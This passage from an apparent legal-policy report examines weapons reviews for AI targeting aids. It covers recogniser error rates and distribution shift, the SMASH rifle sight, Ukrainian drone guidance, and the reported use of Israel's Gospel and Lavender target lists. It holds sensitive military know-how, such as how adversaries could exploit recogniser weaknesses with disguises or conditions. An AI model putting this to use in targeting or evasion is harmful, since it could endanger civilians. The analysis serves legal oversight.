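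Those omissions can account for most of a system's errors. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 2 per cent in the conditions covered by its trials, which make up four-fifths of its use, and 30 per cent in the untested fifth. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 per cent, nearly four times the trial rate, and about four-fifths of all errors occur in the untested conditions. If the lawyer restricts the system to the tested conditions, the rate returns to 2 per cent, provided that commanders can tell when they have left those conditions.

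Enemies who learn that a certain setting or disguise confuses the recogniser will use it as often as they can, and the untested fifth may become half. The overall rate would then rise from 7.6 to 16 per cent with no change to the software. The lawyer should therefore treat the 7.6 per cent as an estimate for an enemy who isn't trying to deceive the system.

Reviewers also have to convert error rates into numbers of objects. Suppose the recogniser from the earlier example of the town, with its false alarm rate of 2 per cent and precision of about 31 per cent, scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It marks 90 of the targets and 198 other objects. Reviewers need to discuss those 198 wrong marks with the operators, because somebody has to catch them. If operators reject nine out of ten of the wrong marks and keep all 90 real targets, about 20 of the remaining 110 marked objects,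 or 18 per cent, are still wrong.

If unfamiliar surroundings raised the false alarm rate to 10 per cent, the recogniser would mark 990 wrong objects, and its precision would drop to about 8 per cent. Operators who still rejected nine out of ten wrong marks would approve 99 wrong objects and 90 real targets. More than half of their approvals would be wrong, even though they had checked as carefully as before.

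### Why no error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate

No treaty sets an error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. The ban on indiscriminate weapons depends on whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) summarises recent proposals on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The UN draft under discussion in March 2026 would have prohibited a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, and the ICRC has proposed a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that no binding standards exist for how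 states validate military AI.

A universal limit on error rates would be hard to choose. Lawyers would have to decide whether to count errors per object, per attack or per hour of flight. Even a false alarm rate of 2 per cent per object produced 198 wrong marks in the example above. The same rate is much less dangerous over a column of tanks than near a town. The limit would also depend on the available alternative, since a recogniser with a 5 per cent error rate may be better than unguided artillery but worse than a trained observer with time to look.

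More fundamentally, the rule is about control, and accuracy is only part of that. Suppose one recogniser is wrong 30 per cent of the time in snow and almost never otherwise, while another is wrong 8 per cent of the time for reasons nobody has found. The first has the higher error rate in its worst setting, but a reviewer can forbid its use in snow, whereas no known condition explains the second's errors, so the reviewer has no particular use to forbid. Distribution shift is therefore a legal problem as well as an engineering one, because it can make errors unpredictable as well as more frequent.

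If an army expected to use an autonomous weapon where three-quarters of its identifications were wrong, it could hardly claim that its soldiers were directing the weapon at military objectives. For error rates between that and near zero, each state has to set its own limit for each weapon and setting, and should be able to justify that limit.

### Could a good record be luck?

According to the black-box objection, a good test record may be luck if nobody can explain the software's answers. Evidence from MSTAR, a dataset of radar images of ten military vehicles, partly supports this. Two US defence agencies released the dataset in the 1990s, and modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained on these strips still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared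 with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had warned about such background clues in 2004 and 2005, but MSTAR remained the field's main benchmark. Someone who saw only the 99 per cent score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The usual reply is that states have always approved weapons based on test results. Nobody predicts the path of every shell fragment, and few reviewing lawyers could explain the chemistry of an explosive. Patriot shot down a Tornado aircraft even though engineers could read the system's classification rules line by line. If the trials represent the expected use, it arguably shouldn't matter whether the device contains a fuse or a neural network.

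This reply is largely right about tested conditions, but physics helps more with untested ones than the reply suggests. A gun that is accurate at 10 and 20 kilometres will normally be accurate at 15 as well, and engineers know why. They can't be as sure about a learned recogniser. One of Shaya's networks, trained on images at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, scored 73 per cent at those angles but only about 57 per cent at 30 and 45 degrees. A given number of trials therefore establishes performance over a narrower range of conditions for a recogniser than for a gun.

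Reviewers can reduce the role of luck without understanding the whole network. Shaya recommends that researchers report results for the background alone and the vehicle alone next to every accuracy figure, which takes only two extra training runs. A lawyer could routinely ask how well the same kind of recogniser performs with the target removed. If it does almost as well, the original accuracy figure is poor evidence that the system recognises targets. Such checks find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for, so they make an unexplained system less worrying but do not make it explainable.

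### Finding weaknesses before fielding

Catalogues of scenarios help reviewers ask about situations they might not have thought of. The compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in June 2026, describes possible uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. One of its stated purposes is to support national legal reviews, and Copeland was among the experts consulted. Users can vary the operational details and add their own country's doctrine. The compendium deliberately gives no legal conclusions. To learn how a recogniser will behave in a scenario, engineers still have to collect images or fly trials that match it.

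In a stress test, engineers can change one condition at a time and measure how it affects performance. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) does this for drone detectors by adding simulated weather to the same scenes. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while falling leaves barely affected overall accuracy but caused more false detections. Reviewers can easily turn results like these into conditions of use, such as a ban on relying on the detector in fog. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), engineers cannot separate the causes of failure this way using existing collections of aerial images, because too many conditions vary together.

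Simulated snow may differ from real snow in ways that people cannot see but that affect a network's output. Failure in simulation is therefore a good reason to restrict a weapon or test it further, but success in simulation does little to justify approving it.

Developers can also use simulated images for training. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how far simulated images can replace real ones. They trained a detector to find vehicles in thermal images from three drone datasets, where it had a mean average precision (mAP) of 63.3. They then tested it on two new datasets, one similar to the training data and one filmed from a height of only 5 to 20 metres, whereas most of the training images came from 80 metres or more. For each new dataset, they retrained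 the detector with various kinds of extra images from the same setting.

| Extra training images | mAP in the similar setting | mAP in the low-flight setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary photographs in shades of grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Photographs converted to simulated thermal images (best version) | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| Both of these together (best version) | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

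Simulation closed more than half of the gap to real thermal images in both settings. But one image generator lowered the scores to 46.3 and 21.1. It had moved some of the vehicles, so the labels no longer matched the images.

The most useful finding for a reviewer may be that the detector's score on the three familiar datasets stayed within about half a point of 63.3, whatever images the researchers added. An army that retested only on its old images could not have told the helpful updates from the harmful one.

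Software can also try to detect unfamiliar input and pass the decision to a human. If this worked reliably, commanders would know when they had left the tested conditions. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the usual statistical guarantees hold only if the new data resemble the data engineers used to set the warning. Combining several networks often improves the confidence scores under moderate changes, but severe changes can still lead to confident mistakes.

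A high success rate for such warnings may also reflect easy tests. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tests radar recognisers on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including random noise, pictures of unrelated objects, and familiar military vehicles seen from a steeper angle. An army is more likely to encounter the steeper angle than the noise, so the lawyer should ask for the steeper-angle result separately.

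Shaya suggests a simpler warning that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. Radar operators normally know the angle of each image, so the system can compare it with the nearest angle in its library for every vehicle type and alert an analyst if the gap is large. The same check would work for flight height or the model of camera. It wouldn't help with tyres on a tank, because the image's technical data wouldn't show that the tank looked different.

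Trials on the intended terrain with the intended camera provide the best evidence. They also produce images for retraining, which doesn't always require many. In the low-flight setting, Eker and colleagues doubled the detector's score by adding 1,028 real images, equal to about 4 per cent of the number in the three original datasets.

Local trials have a drawback, however. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a system in one place can make it worse elsewhere, even in environments its training data included. In the Dutch experiment, the score on the familiar datasets rose slightly when the researchers added local images, but they had kept all the old images in the training set. An army that discarded the old images to specialise its recogniser would be taking a bigger risk.

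Testing on the intended ground may also be impossible, because it belongs to the enemy or because nobody knows where the next war will be. Similar terrain at home is then the best substitute, and the approval should be limited to places that resemble it. Even trials on perfect terrain would not show how an enemy might adapt afterwards. Armies can partly make up for this by having a separate team try to deceive the recogniser without telling its developers how. The lawyer should see that team's results too, because if a cheap disguise can make the system mark civilian vehicles as targets, users may be unable to direct the system as the law requires.

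## Rifle sights and drone guidance: learned aids added to existing weapons

Armed forces have already fitted learned targeting aids to assault rifles and small attack drones. The SMASH rifle sight follows a target that a soldier has chosen and times the shot. In Ukraine, guidance software steers drones over the last stretch of flight when jamming cuts off the pilot. Both may be harder to review legally than they seem, even though a human still picks the target. Lawyers may have approved the rifle decades before the sight was added, and the few public test results are mostly hit counts, which are only part of what a reviewer needs to know.

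### What the SMASH sight does

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, which mounts on a rifle like an ordinary sight. Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2023), describe how a soldier uses it. The soldier holds down a button near the front of the weapon, and the sight draws a rectangle around every potential target in view. When the soldier picks one and releases the button, the sight locks on. A small computer uses the target's speed and direction and the rifle's ballistics to calculate where the target will be when the bullet arrives. When the soldier pulls the trigger, the rifle fires only if the barrel is pointing where the computer has calculated. A slight shake of the weapon switches the sight off and lets the soldier fire freely.

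The IDF first used a heavier version of the SMASH sight in 2018 against incendiary kites and balloons. By December 2023, its soldiers had thousands of the sights in the war against Hamas. An officer in the military's development directorate said SMASH quadruples a soldier's chance of hitting a moving target. The officer spoke of hitting "an individual or an object", so the army was not using it only against drones. The directorate was still developing a way for soldiers to recognise their own troops through the sight.

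Public descriptions conflict on whether the soldier or the sight decides when to fire. US Army photographer Magana (2025) wrote in *U.S. Army tests C-UAS equipment in tactical scenarios during Project Flytrap* that the lock-on functions "fire automatically", while the IDF and the manufacturer both say the soldier decides. The caption may be loosely worded, but a reviewer should find out which account is correct. A soldier who has to hold the trigger until the barrel lines up can stop the shot by letting go, but if one pull allows the sight to fire whenever it is ready, the soldier may have no time to reconsider.

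It is also unclear how much of SMASH is learned. Smart Shooter describes its whole product line as based on artificial intelligence, computer vision and machine learning, but does not say which functions use which. *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) quotes Scott Thompson, head of the company's US operations, as saying that the sight tracks targets and times the shot with "computer vision, AI, and advanced algorithms". The trade journalist Egozi reports in *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation* that machine learning helps the sight detect, lock on to and follow targets. That is plausible, since learned software is good at finding objects in pictures, while a bullet's path can be calculated from physics. A reviewer could check the ballistic calculation as for any older fire-control computer,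 but would have to consider distribution shift in the marking and tracking.

### Buyers and public trials

Britain first ordered 225 sights for £4.6 million, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*. The defence ministry's purchasing agency, DE&S, placed the order under a five-year framework worth up to £20 million. Schogol (2025) reported in *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones* that US Marine units were due to start receiving the sight in October 2025. In March 2026 a Pentagon task force bought 210 more, and in May the US Army announced a $10.7 million order. The largest deal, a US framework agreement of September 2026, allows purchases of up to $150 million over three years but does not commit the Pentagon to buying that much, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception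 deal* (2026).

These buyers have published little about the sight's performance. The US Army tested an earlier model at Aberdeen Proving Ground in 2020, firing thousands of rounds at fixed, pop-up and moving targets between 25 and 400 metres away. It compared the sight with standard army optics, which is the right comparison, but *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) gives no results. DE&S mentions "trials and testing" but gives no results either.

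According to Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*, the sight's manufacturer, Smart Shooter, claimed that soldiers in a Dutch army trial in Austria hit all 67 target drones at ranges of up to 200 metres, with no more than three locked shots at each. Because the soldiers could take up to three shots at each drone, they could have missed often and still achieved this result. If the shots were independent, a sight that missed one time in three would still hit about 96 per cent of drones within three shots, and would have about an 8 per cent chance of hitting all 67. Bullets that miss can hit people who live behind the drone, so a reviewer should ask how many shots the soldiers fired.

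### Drone guidance after the link is lost

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by watching video from its camera. If jamming cuts the link on the final approach, an ordinary drone usually misses. In July 2026 two Ukrainian companies, The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, obtained codification, the administrative step that lets Ukraine's armed forces order a product, for the Kolibri 10 Advance. This drone has a guidance module called TFL-1, which can complete the attack without the link once the pilot has locked on to a target, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026).

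The label "AI module" doesn't show which functions are learned. Software can follow a patch of pixels from one video frame to the next without training data. Recognising the same truck after it has passed behind some trees is harder, and developers usually train a network to do it. A simple tracker may drift off the truck and on to the road beside it, whereas a trained recogniser may mistake a different truck for the original.

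Public trial figures for comparable weapons are scarce. At an exercise in Lithuania in 2026, the US Army tried the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing that tracks targets with onboard computer vision. It flew 17 sorties under jamming and scored 15 hits and two near misses, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. That is a hit rate of 88 per cent, but with so few flights, the true rate could be as low as about two thirds.

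### Does the aid make the weapon new?

The sight is new to the state buying it, so it needs its own review if it counts as a weapon or a means of warfare. Fitting it may also materially change the rifle, which would be a second reason for a review. If the IDF is even roughly right about the improvement in accuracy, SMASH directly affects a force's ability to attack, and it is hard to see how it could fall outside the definition of a means of warfare.

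For most states, it therefore makes little difference whether the sight is part of the weapon. It matters more in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits a weapon system to the weapon and the necessary components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A sight has no such effect, so it could escape review under that wording. The Pentagon's current directive on autonomy is a better guide, because it treats timing the shot and guiding a munition as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs a legal review.

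In a joint paper for the UN talks in 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed the more useful test of whether a component is an integral element of the weapon. Under this test, they would review a missile's targeting sensor together with the missile. Otherwise, lawyers could approve the engine and warhead without learning what the missile would hit. Buchan applies the same reasoning to radars and software that are critical to enabling an attack.

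One way to apply the test is to imagine the weapon without the component. A jammed drone without TFL-1 can't finish its attack, so the module is clearly integral to attacks under jamming. A rifle without SMASH still fires, and soldiers can shoot people with plain sights. Small, fast drones are much harder to hit, so SMASH is closer to being a critical component when soldiers use it against drones.

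Buchan's example of Iron Dome is the clearest case of software and weapon forming one system, because the process from identifying a rocket to engaging it runs without human intervention. With SMASH, a soldier intervenes twice, by choosing the target and by pulling the trigger. With TFL-1, the last human intervention may be when the pilot locks on.

An unbroken chain between software and weapon is good evidence that they belong together, but they can still belong together when a human decision breaks the chain. A missile, for example, still depends on its sensor after a human has chosen the target. The Dutch and Swiss test is therefore the better guide for fire-control aids.

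Reviewing the parts together also makes the approval more specific. Thompson says that SMASH fits any type of assault rifle, but its calculations depend on the rifle it is mounted on, so the results of a trial with one rifle and one type of ammunition may not apply to another. Smart Shooter also sells the Hopper, a remote-controlled gun mount with the same fire-control technology, for use against people, vehicles and drones. Approval of the rifle sight shouldn't cover the Hopper, because a remote operator can't shake a gun on a mast to override the sight and may see less of what is happening around the target.

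### What to ask about a locked target

A reviewer needs to know above all whether the aid stays on the target the human chose. Hit rates can conceal switches to another target. Suppose a sight hits the person it is tracking in 95 of 100 engagements, but in four of those 95 it has switched to somebody else who crossed the picture. The trial report would record a 95 per cent hit rate, although the soldiers hit the people they had chosen only 91 times. Testers should record the chosen target separately from the target hit, and many trials should involve similar people or vehicles crossing paths.

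For drones, the kind of weapon under review can depend on how the target is chosen. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes a target that the operator has selected in advance from a category whose members the system must find for itself. In the first case, the operator must verify before the attack that the particular object is a military objective. In the second, Sari argues, nobody can complete the verification when the weapon is switched on, because the duty concerns the actual person or object, and nobody yet knows which one it will be. The ICRC, by contrast, wants the operator to complete the verification before launch.

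A guidance module may begin in the first case and end in the second. Suppose the pilot locks on to one truck, it disappears behind a barn, and the module picks up the next truck that comes out. If the software accepts any similar truck, it has in effect started to select targets, however the manufacturer describes it. A reviewer should find out what the drone does when it loses its target. It might fly on to the last known position, search for something similar, or break off and land or self-destruct in open ground. Each option creates a different danger for people nearby, and the safest one depends on the terrain.

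Civilians can also come into view after the drone locks on. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away takes 18 seconds to arrive, long enough for somebody to walk about 25 metres. If it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful, the rule on precautions requires the pilot to turn the drone away, but the pilot can do so only while the link works. A reviewer could shorten this period by limiting the distance from which pilots may lock on in populated places, or could forbid attacks there when pilots expect jamming.

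The soldier with SMASH is in a better position, because the delay between pulling the trigger and firing will usually be short. Thompson told Schogol that shooters can unlock the sight to fire at will. That helps a soldier under attack, but it doesn't show how to prevent a shot. The trials should establish how long the rifle can delay a shot, whether releasing the trigger always cancels it, and what happens if a child runs in front of the target during the delay.

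### Shooting at drones and shooting at people

Most recent buyers want SMASH for shooting down drones, which is the easier use to approve. A drone can't surrender, and one that flies towards a base in wartime is usually hostile. Sari notes that older automated defences, such as the Phalanx gun that navies have used since 1980, have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Shooting at drones near a town is riskier, because falling bullets could hit people and the drone may belong to a journalist or to the soldiers' own army.

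In the IDF's account, the smart sight's rectangles mark potential targets, and nothing suggests that they distinguish fighters from civilians. A tired soldier may still take a rectangle as a hint that the person inside it is hostile. A reviewer could test this by having the same soldiers use both the smart sight and an ordinary one in scenes that include civilians, and counting how often they decide to fire at the wrong person with each.

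| What the trials should cover | Against drones | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that the sight might mark | Birds, friendly drones, civilian drones | Civilians, friendly troops, people who are wounded or surrendering |
| Ways to lose the target | Several drones crossing, trees and buildings behind them | People crossing or walking close together |
| Harm from misses | Where bullets fired upwards come down | Who is beside and behind the target |
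| Comparison | Ordinary sights and other defences against drones | The same soldiers with ordinary sights, including decisions not to fire |

Better aim can also protect civilians. Suppose a soldier with an ordinary sight hits a moving target with one shot in five, and SMASH raises that to four in five. Twenty hits would then take 25 shots instead of 100, and stray bullets would fall from 80 to 5. This is a strong argument for the sight, and a review of only its failures would miss it. But a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter would also be four times as likely to hit the farmer. The benefit depends on how well soldiers choose their targets, which the Dutch trial couldn't measure because its only targets were drones.

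According to Thompson, a double click switches the sight from ground targets to drones. If a state buys the sight for use against drones and has evidence only for that use, the approval should say whether soldiers may also use the lock on people. Soldiers may soon disregard a ban in a firefight, so a state that wants to prevent this use should ask the manufacturer to disable the ground mode.

### Why the buyer cannot rely on the seller

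Wing Commander Mark Bowden, who led the British Army's counter-drone programmes, called SMASH "a proven capability already in service with our allies and partners". Service with allies is a good reason to consider a product, but it can't replace the buyer's own review. Israel told the UN talks in 2016 that legal reviews are the best way to ensure a state uses only lawful weapons. But because Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, even an excellent Israeli review would have applied a different set of treaties from a British one.

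The facts also differ, since an Israeli review might concern street fighting in Gaza with Israeli rifles, while Britain mainly wants its SA80s to hit drones. The seller also has an interest in the answer. Smart Shooter can truthfully report 67 hits out of 67 and leave out the number of shots, because buyers of drone defences are unlikely to ask about stray bullets.

Buchan points out that reviewers may need to consult the private companies that developed a weapon. They can do this properly only if the contract obliges the company to answer. Britain's contract is with Viking Arms, a Yorkshire supplier, but Smart Shooter in Israel designed the software. If the contract requires the supplier to hand over "all available data", reviewers might receive only a user manual. The contract should also bind the developer to disclose what the training images showed, the error rates in each setting, and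 any serious faults that other customers have found.

The buyer also needs the right to run its own trials, with its own rifles and soldiers, and to get recordings of what the sight was tracking at each moment. Without those recordings, testers can count holes in targets but can't tell whether the sight's lock had moved to something else. Playing recorded video through each new version of the software would also help, so that an update doesn't always require another week on the range.

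Long contracts are most likely to go wrong over software updates. A sight delivered in the fifth year of the British framework may look the same as one from the first year but contain different software. Each order should therefore name the software version, and the supplier should have to announce changes in advance, explain what they affect, and let the buyer keep the old version until testing is complete. Security fixes may need to be installed before testing is complete, with use of the sight limited until then.

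A large customer can insist on such terms. The American framework does not commit the Pentagon to a set quantity, so the Pentagon can refuse to place further orders if the company withholds data. A small country with a single order has much less leverage, and its best chance may be to negotiate with others. Haste weakens even a large buyer's position, because data rights are hard to add once the sights have arrived. The task force that bought 210 sights in March completed the contracts at a "record pace", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*, though that doesn't mean it skipped the legal review.

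### Ukraine: fast production and little public information about reviews

Article 36 applies in wartime as well as peacetime, and Ukraine is a party to the Protocol. But Ukraine uses so many drones that reviewing them is difficult. In 2025 the retired US Marine colonel Mark Cancian told Schogol that Ukraine was using 10,000 to 20,000 small drones a week. At that rate, its forces would use 60,000 to 120,000 in the six weeks that a careful review might take. Many of these drones have no guidance software, and there are no reliable public figures on how often developers update the software on the rest. Developers have good reason to update it often, though, because the jamming and camouflage that the drones face keep changing.

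Little is publicly known about how Ukraine reviews these systems. Its delegate spoke in detail about legal reviews at the UN talks in September 2026, and the Red Cross meeting in Kyiv that April dealt with weapons that many small workshops modify at once. Neither shows who reviewed TFL-1, on what evidence, or whether a new version needs another review. Codification doesn't show this either, because it is a purchasing step. Limits approved in advance could work here too, as they could for the recogniser that an army retrains every month. They might include a maximum locking distance and a ban on switching to a new target.

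Reports also disagree about how far Ukraine and Russia have moved beyond human-chosen targets. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, writes of autonomous weapons causing daily casualties in the war. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but can't yet fully replace the operator. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "autonomous", which is easily applied to a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose. This report does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

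Two attacks reported in 2026 seem to have gone further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article calling for a treaty, describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate what its drones can do. If the description is accurate, though, a reviewer could hardly approve such a weapon for any area where a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender, might be present.

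The evidence for the second attack is stronger because investigators could examine the drone. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that it flew without any link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators selected a category of target, but this is less certain. If they instead selected those particular tanks, the drone would be closer to a guided missile.

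On this account, the three civilians died because the drone hit a building on the way to its target, so even perfect target recognition might not have saved them. Copeland's functional review would normally leave out navigation, which is a mistake for a drone that carries its warhead through a town. The reviewer needs to know how often the drone crashes on the way to its target and what the warhead does when that happens.

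## Gospel and Lavender: is a system that recommends targets reviewed at all?

Israel's Gospel and Lavender recommend targets but control no weapon. Gospel points analysts to buildings and other structures, and Lavender to people who may belong to armed groups. It is therefore less clear what a reviewer should test than with a rifle sight or guidance module, which works with a particular weapon. A mistake in either system can lead to a strike on the wrong house if nobody catches it, but a government could still argue that the software is an office tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the duty to review weapons doesn't cover it.

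### What journalists report

Israel's armed forces (the IDF) first used Gospel in 2021. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, who said that an AI-based system produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. In the past, the army had sometimes found 50 a year in Gaza. According to a former intelligence officer, a human looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

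More is known about Lavender. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. By their account, developers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar patterns and scored nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of what could raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

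Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender, and probably Gospel, uses a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers label some people as members of armed groups, and the algorithm searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians. This makes the false alarm rate hard to measure, because an unlabelled person with a high score could be an undiscovered member of an armed group or a civilian flagged by mistake.

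The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, only to confirm that the target was a man. The same officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people.

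According to these sources, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who used a phone that a militant had once owned. One source who worked with the team that trained the system said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If so, some of the errors came from the training labels, and even an algorithm that learned those labels perfectly would have marked the wrong people.

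### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) gives a very different account in a paper last updated in October 2026. It says that Gospel suggests objects an analyst might investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that nobody becomes a target just by being in it.

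In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

The military's descriptions of Gospel also differ in emphasis. In November 2023 its spokesperson praised the system for helping to produce targets "at a fast pace", but the later paper says that such tools cannot "generate targets on their own". Both statements could be true if analysts turn the suggestions into targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large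 scale.

The two accounts partly describe different things. The IDF mostly sets out what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. An army can have a strict rule about independent checks and still fail to follow it under pressure. The Jerusalem Post wrote of a debate among senior officers about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, which suggests there was some concern inside the military too.

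Neither account contains the evidence a reviewer would need. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't verify their figures. The IDF's paper gives no error rate, no average time per check and no share of suggestions that analysts reject. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used the tools, or how much other intelligence it combined with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

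The 90 per cent figure is a precision, so if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. That would still be a false alarm rate of less than 0.2 per cent, because almost everyone in Gaza is a civilian. The other 33,300 would exceed Israel's estimate of roughly 30,000 Hamas members. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every fighter in Gaza. It seems more likely that precision was lower when the list was longest, or that the army was using looser criteria to count people as militants. One of the officers said that the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broader.

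### Weapon, means or method?

Article 36 does not bind Israel, and Israel's 2016 statement endorsing legal reviews referred to "new weapons". The IDF's paper on Gospel and Lavender does not mention a legal review of either tool, so it is unknown whether Israel reviewed them. If Buchan is right that even states outside the Protocol must make some check before fielding, Israel had to check any tool that counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

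Lavender produces a list of names, which injures nobody by itself, so it is hard to describe as a weapon. Buchan classes both Gospel and Lavender as means of warfare because they help humans identify enemy forces and structures, and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. This argument applies even though humans make the final decision. Buchan cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support, and quotes a SIPRI test under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting.

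Lawyers once treated "means" and "weapons" as nearly the same thing. In a 2022 article on an ICRC blog, the legal scholar Klonowska describes how cyber operations widened the category of means to include software that turns collected information into "active disruption", but not software that only collects information for espionage. Lavender could fit either description. It resembles espionage software when analysts search it as a database, but it is part of the attack when officers order strikes from its list.

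Such systems could also come under review as methods of warfare. A method is the way forces generally use their weapons, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than one unit's tactics. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, argues that decision-support systems can play a critical part in warfare even if they never attack a target themselves. Buchan reads Klonowska as concluding that they amount at least to methods. The proposed test is whether a technology makes humanitarian law harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

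Whether Lavender is classed as a means or a method of warfare affects what the lawyer examines. A review of it as a means would concentrate on the software. If the journalists' sources are right, the larger legal problem was the practice of bombing the homes of thousands of junior suspects with hardly any checks, which a review of methods would have to consider directly.

A target list on a headquarters computer probably needs no review under the narrower American policy unless it is an integral component of a weapon, but the British procedure would cover it. States therefore disagree in practice about which systems need review, and no court or treaty body has settled the question.

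### How recommending a target differs from attacking it

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published by SIPRI. They divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support systems can contribute to all four. Using them to set objectives is still mostly an aspiration, however.

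An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human believes it and acts on it. The main legal worry about autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control what they do after activation, while for decision-support systems it is that users will rely too heavily on recommendations when making legal judgements.

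These differences can disappear in use. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of Patriot, which can either wait for its operator to engage a target or fire automatically. They warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Whether a system works this way depends on who may authorise an attack, how quickly they have to work, and whether the software passes targets straight to a weapon, so a lawyer can't find out by reading the code.

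Blanchard and Bruun report that autonomous weapons clearly fall under Article 36's legal review requirement, but that it is less certain whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC has argued that decision-support systems are means of warfare when forces build them into weapon platforms, and methods of warfare when they influence how forces use weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically.

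### Trying the definitions on a map, a threat display and a target list

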